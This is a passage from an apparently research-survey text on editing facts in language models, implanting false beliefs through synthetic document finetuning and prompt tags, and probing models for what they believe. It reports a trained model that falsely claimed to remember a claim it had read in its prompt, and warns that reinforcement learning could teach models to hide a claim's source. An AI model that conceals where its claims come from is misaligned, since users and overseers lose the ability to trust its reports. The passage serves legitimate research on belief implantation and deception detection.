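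In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on questions that depend on chains of two to four facts. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. They used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact, and edited one to four facts in each. A model got credit if it answered any of three wordings of the final question correctly. The table gives GPT-J's results in percent.

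| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Final question | Final question, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with ROME, GPT-J could recall every link in 84.6% of the chains but answered only 7.4% of the final questions. Some of this gap comes from a general difficulty with combining facts, since the unedited model knew every fact and still failed on most of the questions. The unedited model may also have had an advantage, because its training text probably named the prime minister's wife explicitly, so it could sometimes answer without combining facts. The edited model couldn't do this because no text contained the consequences of an invented fact. Step-by-step reasoning helped the edited model, presumably because it could write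 down the new prime minister's name and then recall that person's spouse, but it still answered only half as many questions as the unedited model.

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, MeLLo, keeps the edits in a store outside the model. It splits a question into steps and checks each tentative answer against the store. MeLLo did much better than the methods that change the model's weights, but like the agent memories, it leaves the model's beliefs unchanged.

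### An invented world with a known right answer

RippleEdits and MQuAKE test consequences that are certain, but many real consequences are only likely. For example, learning that someone trained as an architect makes it more probable that she works as one. Measuring such cases requires knowing how probable each consequence should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) made this possible in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* by inventing a world and training a model on text about it.

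The world has 100,000 facts, adapted from the database Wikidata, and ten relations in five linked pairs. For instance, where people studied affects their occupation, and their place of birth affects their citizenship. The text has ten short sentences about each fact. At least six give the true answer, and the rest may give other answers. Other sentences call statements true or false, or join them with "and", "or" and "not". Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million parameters on this text, which has 204 million tokens, for about five passes. The model memorized over 90% of the facts.

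They also fitted a Bayesian reasoner to the same text. It estimates where a person studied by counting sentences, and then works out the person's occupation from the occupations of everyone who studied at each place:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

where the sum runs over all the schools. An edit counts as just enough new observations to raise the new fact's probability to 0.95.

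In one test, the edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied, from a place labeled "scions" in the data to San Salvador University. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the only two schools, and that scions appears in eight of the ten sentences and San Salvador in the other two. The reasoner starts with one imaginary observation of each school, so it gives scions a probability of 9/12 = 0.75. Suppose also that 20% of people from scions and 90% of people from San Salvador are politicians, and that the rest are Hollywood producers. The probability that Coates is a politician is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375, so she is more likely a producer. The edit adds 168 observations of San Salvador, enough to raise that school's probability to (3 + 168)/(12 + 168) = 0.95. The probability that she is a politician then rises to 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.865.

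In the real test too, the occupation the reasoner rated most likely for Coates changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned her new university but did not change its answer about her occupation.

Hase and colleagues ran 5,000 such tests. They edited the model with rank-one LoRA finetuning, a method closely related to ROME that trains a small addition to the same kind of weight matrix for 40 steps. The table shows the edits for which the downstream answer should change. Accuracy is how often the model's answer matches the reasoner's most likely answer, and error is the average distance between the model's probability and the reasoner's.

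| Sentence tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited sentence | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The downstream fact | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another relation and subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The edit changed the correct answer, and the model presumably kept giving the old one, as it did for Coates, so the fall from 0.97 to 0.01 does not mean that the edit destroyed what the model knew. Over all the edits, downstream accuracy fell only from 0.93 to 0.76, because a method that never affects downstream facts gets a perfect score on those that should stay the same.

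It is less clear that the model was wrong to keep the old answer. The text stated Coates's occupation directly in several sentences, but the reasoner gives these no special weight because in the invented world a person's occupation depends only on the school. In the actual world, someone who had read six times that Coates was a producer could reasonably still believe it after learning that she had attended a different university. In a TMS, the direct reports would be a separate justification that keeps the belief IN. AGM theory would not require a change either, because the new university does not contradict the old occupation. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models could be used as the standard. Their result shows that the edited model did not infer occupation from education, which is a fault only if it had no better evidence.

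### What the coherence scores measure

Four other scores compare the model's probabilities with one another rather than with the reasoner's. Each score is the average gap between the two sides of an equation, where A is the edited sentence and B is another sentence chosen at random. The figures are for all edits, before and after editing.

- Truth label: the probability of completing A with the new answer should equal the probability of "true" after "A is" (0.40 before, 0.52 after).
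- Negation: P(A) = 1 − P(not A) (0.22 before, 0.23 after).
- Conjunction: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) (0.34 before and after).
- Disjunction: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B) (0.21 before and after).

The truth-label score is the most damaging result. A gap of 0.52 would result if the model completed "Grace Stone Coates educated at" with the new university 95% of the time but gave the completed sentence only a 43% probability of being true. No theory of rational belief allows this mismatch, and direct evidence about Coates's occupation cannot justify it. The gap also grew, from 0.33 to 0.54, when the edit corrected a fact that the model had failed to learn.

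The equations for "and" and "or" hold only if A and B are independent. In the invented example above, let A be that Coates studied at San Salvador and B that she is a politician. After the edit, P(A and B) is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, while P(A) × P(B) is 0.95 × 0.865 = 0.822, so even the Bayesian reasoner would get an error of about 0.03. This error matters little when B is chosen at random, and it cannot explain gaps of 0.34.

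These gaps were already large before any edit. Hase and colleagues say the model does not seem to have learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so the unchanged scores are little help in judging the effects of editing. The researchers suggest that a larger model might do better.

### Which answers an edited model should give

It is often unclear what an ideal reasoner would believe after an edit to a real fact. Hase and colleagues list 12 open problems of this kind in their preprint and 13 in the published version. Several arise from AGM theory's assumptions about the believer.

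One problem is that an edit can be compatible with many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both something else. AGM theory leaves the choice to the selection function. An agent that rates the first two options equally, and above any other, believes that both men are American or both are Canadian, but not which. But a benchmark needs the probability that the edited model should give to "American", and AGM theory doesn't supply one because it deals only in full belief. The problem is common. For example, if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, several other addresses would be about equally plausible.

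What a new fact supports also depends on background beliefs, as Hase and colleagues show with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so seeing a green apple oddly seems to support it. The puzzle is resolved by considering how many things are still unobserved. If every raven so far has been black and only one object is left to observe, finding out that it is a green apple proves the claim, but the same observation is almost no evidence if billions of objects are left. Two reasonable agents can therefore learn the same thing and reach different conclusions. AGM theory allows for this because a revision starts from the agent's own beliefs and its own ranking of them. Tests of model editing score every model against the same answers, and Hase and colleagues knew of none that first checked what else the model believed.

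Edits also lack context, because the usual instruction is only a prompt and a new ending, such as "The Space Needle is in" and "London". This omits who reported the change and whether someone moved the tower or the old records were wrong, and each explanation has different consequences. AGM's Success postulate suits a developer who wants a model to accept any correction, but not a chatbot whose users may be lying, which should be able to reject claims that are not credible. Editing benchmarks do not specify which case they test. Even if a developer insisted that the moon is made of cheese, nobody could say what the model should conclude about the rocks that the Apollo missions brought back.

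Another problem is that keeping beliefs coherent takes computation. An ideal AGM agent works out consequences without effort, but a real agent has other things to do, and it is rational for it to stop thinking about a surprising fact before tracing every consequence. Hase and colleagues knew of no study that compared editing methods with equal amounts of computation. Editing can take substantial time even when a method ignores consequences. Meng and colleagues needed about seven and a half hours to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, compared with about half an hour for finetuning.

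### Agent, simulator or database

AGM theory also assumes a single agent with a single belief set K. A language model learns from text by many authors who disagree, and some researchers see it as a simulator that represents whichever author best fits the context. On this view, only the simulated authors have beliefs. An edit might then change what one of them believes and leave the others alone, which could be why edits fail to carry over from one context to another. Revision would need a separate K for each author, and the edit instruction does not specify which K to revise.

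If the model is instead a database, it does not itself aim to be consistent. AGM's operations can still describe what should happen to its contents, but the people who maintain it are responsible for any contradictions. Hase and colleagues think neither picture quite fits models trained on human ratings, because that training rewards true and consistent answers to some extent. Nobody knows how far it turns a simulator or database into an agent. A failed edit therefore has at least three possible explanations: the editing method was bad, the model cannot keep its beliefs coherent, or the model is still reproducing its training text rather than aiming for coherence.

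The third explanation is a serious possibility in their own experiment, because the model had only learned to predict text, and the text was deliberately noisy. Such a model has no beliefs and no duty to be coherent, by an argument that Hofweber and colleagues made the same year. The test still measures how far an edited model is from an ideal reasoner, but by this argument that distance is not evidence of irrationality.

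Even a model that has beliefs may be unable to revise them through weight updates. Training on text prediction and training on human ratings both use fixed data, so neither gives a model practice in revising beliefs when new information arrives. Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect that a few more steps of the same training on one sentence would make the model revise its beliefs rationally. They mention one sign to the contrary, that models sometimes learn more from sources that proved reliable during finetuning.

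### Tests from mined rules

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to look for the consequences of an edit. A program looks for patterns in a database of facts, and a language model turns the patterns into questions. One pattern is that spouses tend to share a nationality. If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's nationality from British to Australian, the benchmark includes a question about her husband's nationality.

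The table shows some of the results on one set of questions. F1 here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the expected answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Knowledge Neurons method changes the individual neurons most closely associated with a fact.

| Method | Model | F1, edited facts | F1, related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 medium | 16.36 | 8.67 |
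| ROME | GPT-2 large | 10.23 | 6.08 |
| Finetuning | GPT-2 large | 24.58 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge Neurons | GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues emphasize that finetuning produced a gap of up to 24 points between edited and related facts. But the scores are low throughout, and the three GPT-2 models date from 2019 and have at most 1.5 billion parameters. Knowledge Neurons did better on related facts than on the edits themselves, probably because the model could answer many of the questions without the edit. One sample question, for example, asks for Carl Sagan's occupation and expects "author". Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take the result as a sign that Knowledge Neurons generalizes well, which seems unlikely because an edit that hardly registered would have little effect on related facts.

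The benchmark's rules also don't always hold. Spouses often have different nationalities, so a model that left Hobson's husband British might be right. A TMS or an AGM agent would change his nationality only if it also accepted the rule that spouses share one. The benchmark makes it easy to write many tests, but it adds little to the evidence from MQuAKE that edits fail to spread.

### The original fact remains

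Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide better evidence about why edits fail. They studied ROME and MEMIT edits, such as replacing "radium" with "krypton" as the element that Marie Curie discovered. They trained a mask, which sets a small share of the weights in an edited layer to zero, to make the original answers more probable than the new ones. They trained the same mask on 3,000 edits and then tested it on 1,700 others.

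The tests covered GPT-2 XL, a three-billion-parameter Llama and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer at most 7% of the time. Setting between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights to zero raised this to 82% to 90% for the edits used to train the mask and 68% to 82% for new edits. A mask trained on other facts can hardly contain the answer about Marie Curie, so the edited model must still have stored it.

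Holmov and colleagues found that an edit makes the changed layer put out an unusually strong signal, which attention in later layers then weights too heavily. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 0.045 for the original facts and 0.87 for ROME's replacements. The later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. When the mask removed the excess attention while ROME made its edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The researchers conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact without erasing it.

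They also think this explains why edits do not spread to related facts. This is plausible, since a model that reaches the fact by another route may bypass the strong signal and give the old answer. But their experiments measured whether edits could be reversed, not whether related answers changed, so the link remains a hypothesis. They did not test newer locate-and-edit methods such as AlphaEdit.

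### Neither contraction nor revision

Unlike an AGM contraction, which adds nothing, a ROME edit always adds a replacement fact. It also leaves in place other statements that imply the old fact. After an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, for example, the model still names it as Seattle's iconic landmark. Because reversing the edited sentence brings the old fact back without any mask, that fact can still count as a belief even if the edit suppresses it elsewhere.

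Revision does not describe the edit any better. The edit satisfies Success on the edited prompt and usually on rewordings of it. But it violates Extensionality, because "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" mean the same and need separate edits. It violates Closure, because the model's answers do not reflect the consequences that MQuAKE tests. It also violates Consistency if the model outputs the name of Coates's new university but labels the sentence naming it false. Finally, the edit skips the first step of the Levi identity, since it adds the new fact without first removing what conflicts with it.

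The nearest classical equivalent to editing one fact in a language model is changing one label in a truth maintenance system from OUT to IN by hand, without letting the program update the linked nodes. The new label has no justification, and every node that depended on the old belief keeps its label.

An edited model therefore believes the new fact only in the narrow sense that it affirms it when asked. For example, it may tell one user that Marie Curie discovered krypton but rely on her discovery of radium when another asks about her work. Its direct answer is then a less reliable guide to what it relies on than before the edit, and a test that compared only direct answers would miss the mismatch. Finetuning on synthetic documents is meant to avoid this by training the model on many texts in which the new claim and its consequences appear together.

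## Implanting a false but coherent set of beliefs

A model edited with ROME gives a new answer about one fact but keeps most of the beliefs that depended on the old answer. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is meant to change those beliefs too, by training the model on thousands of generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers have used SDF to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods and to study how a model behaves when it is wrong about its own situation.

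SDF also directly tests whether coherence indicates truth. If it does, a false belief should conflict with something else the model believes, and enough related questions should expose the conflict. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Many of them then behaved much like facts the model had learned in pre-training.

### How SDF builds a world around a claim

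The process starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true. One such claim is that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its description includes an invented discoverer, brain scans that explain the effect, an analysis of 14 million trades and a hedge fund that profits from it. A description can also settle questions that a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether the year would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

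A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific documents of each type. It writes the documents and revises each one once. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs about $80 per claim. Slocum and colleagues mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the target model to predict the next token, as in pre-training. Each synthetic document began with a fixed tag, which was included in the input but which the model was not trained to predict. Without the tag and the web texts, the model tended to mention the implanted claim when answering unrelated questions.

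The claims fall into four classes, from most to least plausible.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the uprising of December 2024 |
| Events before it ends | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

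The list of later events mistakenly includes the June 2025 shootings of Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened. But the model had no information about the shootings.

### Three parts of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pre-training. It has three parts: the model uses the claim in related tasks, continues to affirm it under scrutiny, and represents it internally the way it represents genuine knowledge. The first part matches the fuller definition of belief, and the third adds evidence from inside the network.

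One of the egregious claims is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether a model uses this claim, Slocum and colleagues ask it to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The question does not mention baking temperatures, but a model that relies on the claim should account for the wear from hotter ovens. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judges whether the answer fits the false claim or the truth, and ambiguous answers do not count.

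In one test of whether the belief withstands scrutiny, Claude 4 Sonnet debates the model over four turns, pointing out contradictions that follow from baking at 450°F and trying to persuade it that the claim is false. In another, the model receives a prompt with a warning that its finetuning included something false and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles.

The internal test uses a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activity. If a is the vector of activity at the end of a statement, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

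P(true) = σ(w · a + b)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The weights w and b come from training the probe on statements about other subjects that are known to be true or false. Slocum and colleagues then apply the probe to statements that give each temperature. The implanted belief passes only if the probe labels 450°F true and 350°F false.

### Prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and they kept the most effective. AlphaEdit is based on MEMIT but restricts each edit to changes that should not disturb a large set of reference facts. Because AlphaEdit needs short edits, they split each description into single-sentence facts.

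AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one detail of a story without the rest. In one false story, Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022 by 52% to 48%. In fact, 59% of voters rejected it. When prompted to scrutinize its beliefs, the edited model still answered that the amendment had failed. Slocum and colleagues explain that a short edit such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect that edit to the others. A longer edit includes this context but blurs the internal representation that AlphaEdit uses as a key. More edits per claim did not reliably help.

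Prompting was much better than AlphaEdit at getting the model to use a claim in related tasks, and so was SDF, except on some egregious claims. But the model often dropped prompted beliefs under scrutiny. When warned about finetuning on false information, the prompted model answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment, while the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. A prompt leaves the model's original knowledge in its weights, so another instruction can lead the model back to it.

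The SDF model also defended its account of the Kansas vote through all four turns of a debate. However, its opponent never mentioned the real result and mainly argued that the story was implausible, for example because such a narrow victory was unlikely to have triggered an immediate ban. A story written to be coherent is well suited to withstand this kind of objection.

Outside evidence worked better. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the SDF models were much less likely to state the implanted claim. But a search that returned the false account similarly shifted the original model toward the false claim, so both models were probably following whatever the search returned.

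Longer reasoning made almost no difference to a model's implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the true and false versions of a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one example about baking cakes, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but it still chose the implanted 450°F. The researchers suggest that training may not have taught these models to question firmly held beliefs, so later reasoning models could do better.

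### Whether related beliefs follow

*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports a separate test on two smaller Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A truth probe measured the probability of each implanted claim, and of 20 related claims that should become more likely if the implanted one is true. For example, if astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, schools are more likely to have updated their science curricula in 2025. The table shows average probabilities before and after training.

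| Implanted claim | Model | Claim itself | Related claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450°F | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| Cakes bake at 450°F | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| A new dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Arithmetic varies by location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Arithmetic varies by location | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

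The related claims rose in all three tests of the smaller model but in only one test of the larger. In the larger model, the probe still rated the implanted claim about cakes slightly less likely than not after training, so that test isn't clear evidence that a belief failed to spread. The dwarf planet claim is also a weak test, because the probe rated it likely from the start. These results don't overturn those from the larger Llama model, because there were so few related claims and some were only loosely connected. But they do show that SDF does not reliably make a model believe the consequences of an implanted belief.

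Training on false documents also affected unrelated beliefs. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probe's average ratings of simple truths and simple falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue barely changed the gap, but training on mathematics narrowed it to 0.75, so false content is not the only possible cause.

### Why agreement mattered more than realism

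Slocum and colleagues tested what makes the documents effective. They began with a poor set, in which some documents contradicted the description, referred to it vaguely or contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the set in several ways, each improving a different feature. Belief rose substantially when the documents agreed with the description and stated its content more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less, and citing famous institutions rather than invented ones made no difference.

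In one experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, although the model easily recognized the documents as false when asked about them. In SDF the model learns to predict the text, and a notice at the top doesn't change the text below it. Unlike a TMS, the model also has no stored justification for the notice to invalidate.

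One kind of warning did prevent belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt gave the false description and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model did not believe the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not what it says in its own voice.

On direct questions about the claim, training on 40,000 paraphrases of the description worked about as well as training on varied documents, but it worked much less well when the model had to use the claim elsewhere. The varied documents had already applied the claim in many settings.

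The process does not depend on whether the claim is true, and Slocum and colleagues also used it to implant true facts for one of their experiments. Documents that agree with one another can make a model's beliefs agree too, even when those beliefs are false.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Egregious claims were the exception. The model that believed in an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Egregious claims also did badly when the model had to choose between the false and true descriptions after reading both. Like ROME, SDF adds the new claim without first removing what conflicts with it. This matters little for a claim about a golfer's decision, but much of what a model has learned depends on the ordinary law of gravity, and 40,000 documents are unlikely to change all of it.

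The ordinary truth probe labeled most implanted claims true and the corresponding facts false, except in the most egregious cases. It gave similar results for prompted models, which often abandoned their claims when challenged, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a stable belief.

The researchers also trained stricter "adversarial" probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not altered. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Because the training set included implanted truths, a probe could not succeed just by recognizing implanted material.

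The probes identified the subtle and egregious claims as false. They failed on all the claims about events after the model's training cutoff, and on three of the five about earlier events. The failures on later events are less surprising, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted those claims. The three failures on earlier events are stronger evidence that SDF can replace a belief without a linear probe detecting it.

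But a detectable difference does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe responded partly to signs of conspiracy theories and hypothetical scenarios, but also to how ordinary a statement seemed. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web text does, so the probe may have detected the documents' style.

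This brittleness partly resembles epistemic entrenchment, the ranking that determines which beliefs an AGM agent gives up first. A law that explains the orbits of planets was harder to dislodge than a sports story, as it should be under such a ranking. But an AGM agent would end up with one law of gravity, while this model kept both the true law and the false one, and which it used depended on the question.

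Entrenchment also differs from probability, which was the best predictor of success. Slocum and colleagues measured how likely the original model was to choose the false answer over the true one, and this explained about 60% of the variation in success on most of their tests. Basic facts tend to be both probable and useful in inquiry, so the study can't show which of the two protects them. The cake claim could help separate them, since recipes overwhelmingly support 350°F but little else depends on it.

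In the tests on smaller models, *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that related beliefs with probabilities near 0 or 1 moved more than those near 0.5. Some of this difference is expected because a probability near 0 has more room to rise, but the result still does not support treating confidence as entrenchment.

### False beliefs supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims, with documents written as if each one were true. During training, the tag contained a claim and the model learned to predict a document based on it. They then tested the model on new claims, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in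 the Himalayas. An answer passed if it relied on the claim and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning named the prompt as the source.

The original Qwen3-8B passed 9% of the time on simple questions, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to models given ordinary SDF on the same claim, except for events after the training data ended.

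The beliefs were weaker under pressure. In one test, the user asked the model to reconsider, then insisted that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model kept the false claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Further training with reinforcement learning raised this to 55%. In the main comparison, however, models trained with ordinary SDF still kept the claim more often.

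Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the claims as false. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of the network into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after a claim in the tag, the original model's top ten contained an average of 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. The trained model's averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the difference almost disappeared.

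But before reinforcement learning, the count did not predict which claims the model would keep under pressure, so the low count did not indicate a firm belief. Training also sharply reduced the count for false statements outside the tag, so it may have weakened the signal in general.

The reinforcement learning stage rewarded the model for relying on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this could teach the model to hide its source without changing what it believes. Even before this stage, a model that had just read that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this. It may have believed the claim, but it gave a false account of where the claim came from. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, mostly followed the prompt openly. It relied on the claims about 90% of the time, but relied on them without citing the prompt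 no more than 20% of the time.

The new method did less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The original Qwen3-8B gave invented rivers, minerals and companies an average probability of 0.8% of being real. This rose to 34% after ordinary SDF on a single claim and to 12% after the new method. Confidence in real things barely changed in either case.

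### Sincere belief and pretense

A model can also give coherent false answers because it is playing a role. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes an experiment where a system prompt told Llama 3.3 to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. The model got perfect scores on four measures that earlier research had used to detect implanted beliefs. Nobody had trained it to believe the claim, so the agreement among its answers was evidence only that it could keep up the pretense.

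The post suggests testing whether the model still acts on a claim when doing so would cause harm. A model that is only pretending has a reason to stop, because its training discourages harmful answers. In Slocum and colleagues' version of this test, the pretending model stated the false claims much less often than the SDF model, both for subtle claims and for claims about events before the training data ended. This suggests that the SDF model was not just pretending, though the test isn't conclusive. The post reports that another model, DeepSeek-R1, could give harmful answers while treating a situation as fictional.

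*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that SDF does not make it easier to determine what a model believes. Researchers know which claim they tried to implant, but they still have to check whether the model believes it, as they would for any other claim, and the model could be role-playing instead.

For the more plausible claims, however, several kinds of evidence suggest that the model really believes them. A model trained to believe that Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf may use the claim in other tasks, defend it in a debate and represent it much as it represents true statements. If so, it is being honest when it tells a user that he turned down the offer, because it believes what it says. A model told to pretend could give the same answers without believing them. A model's coherent answers may therefore be false, and a model that gives false answers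 may still be honest.

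## Using consistency to find true answers without labels

True answers never contradict one another, so if a model knows the answers to a set of questions, those answers should fit together. Some researchers therefore hope to recover what a model knows by searching for the set of answers that fits together best, although false answers can also be coherent. The search doesn't need examples already labeled true or false, so people could use it on questions whose answers they cannot check.

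### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding answers in a network's internal activity instead of its output. CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the network's activity at the end of each. One text in each pair is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. To remove the effect of that word, CCS subtracts the average activity for all "Yes" texts from the activity for each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

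A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the right-hand term penalizes uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Unlike semantic loss, which trains the model, this loss trains only the probe.

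Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When prompts began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS had apparently found something that the model represented but did not output.

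Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts the texts into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues treated as true whichever group gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They suggest that questions joined by "and" could in principle show which group is true.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve zero loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property h of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h gives probabilities of 0 and 1 for every pair, so both terms of the loss are zero. They also proved, for a slightly corrected form of the loss, that given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with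 the same loss that sorts them that way. The proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may not find them.

In practice, CCS training sometimes found features other than the truth. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes then separated the two words perfectly, and accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. In another, the prompt stated, again at random, whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A subtler prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies and gave the right answers about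 everything else. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

The results with Alice are more worrying than those with the two words, because an imagined person's beliefs can satisfy all the consistency rules that a model's own beliefs should satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with richer rules, because a model predicts internet text better if it represents what many different groups believe. They acknowledge that, in the film reviews, the probe may have merely detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text.

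They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods mostly made the same predictions, which suggests that CCS worked largely because of the pairs of texts and that its loss function contributed little.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization scores labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced in June 2025, adds a requirement that CCS lacks. It searches for true-or-false labels yᵢ for a set of statements xᵢ, and gives each complete set of labels the score

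U = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other statements with their labels) − (number of inconsistent pairs)

The sum measures mutual predictability. For each statement, the program shows a pretrained model all the other statements with their labels and records the probability that the model gives to that statement's own label. The constant α, usually 50 at the start, sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to logical consistency. The logical rules are simple, such as the rule that two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct.

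Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rules require opposite labels for statements 1 and 2, and for 3 and 4. Four of the 16 possible labelings satisfy them. In one, only statements 2 and 4 are true. Swapping every label gives another, in which only 1 and 3 are true. Both follow the rules, so we can't use logic to tell the two apart.

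We can show what mutual predictability adds using only statements 2 and 4, because their labels determine the rest. We will assume, using invented numbers, that the model gives probability 0.6 to both being true, 0.2 to both being false, and 0.1 to each case where only one is true.

| Statement 2 | Statement 4 | Probability of each label given the other | Sum of logarithms |
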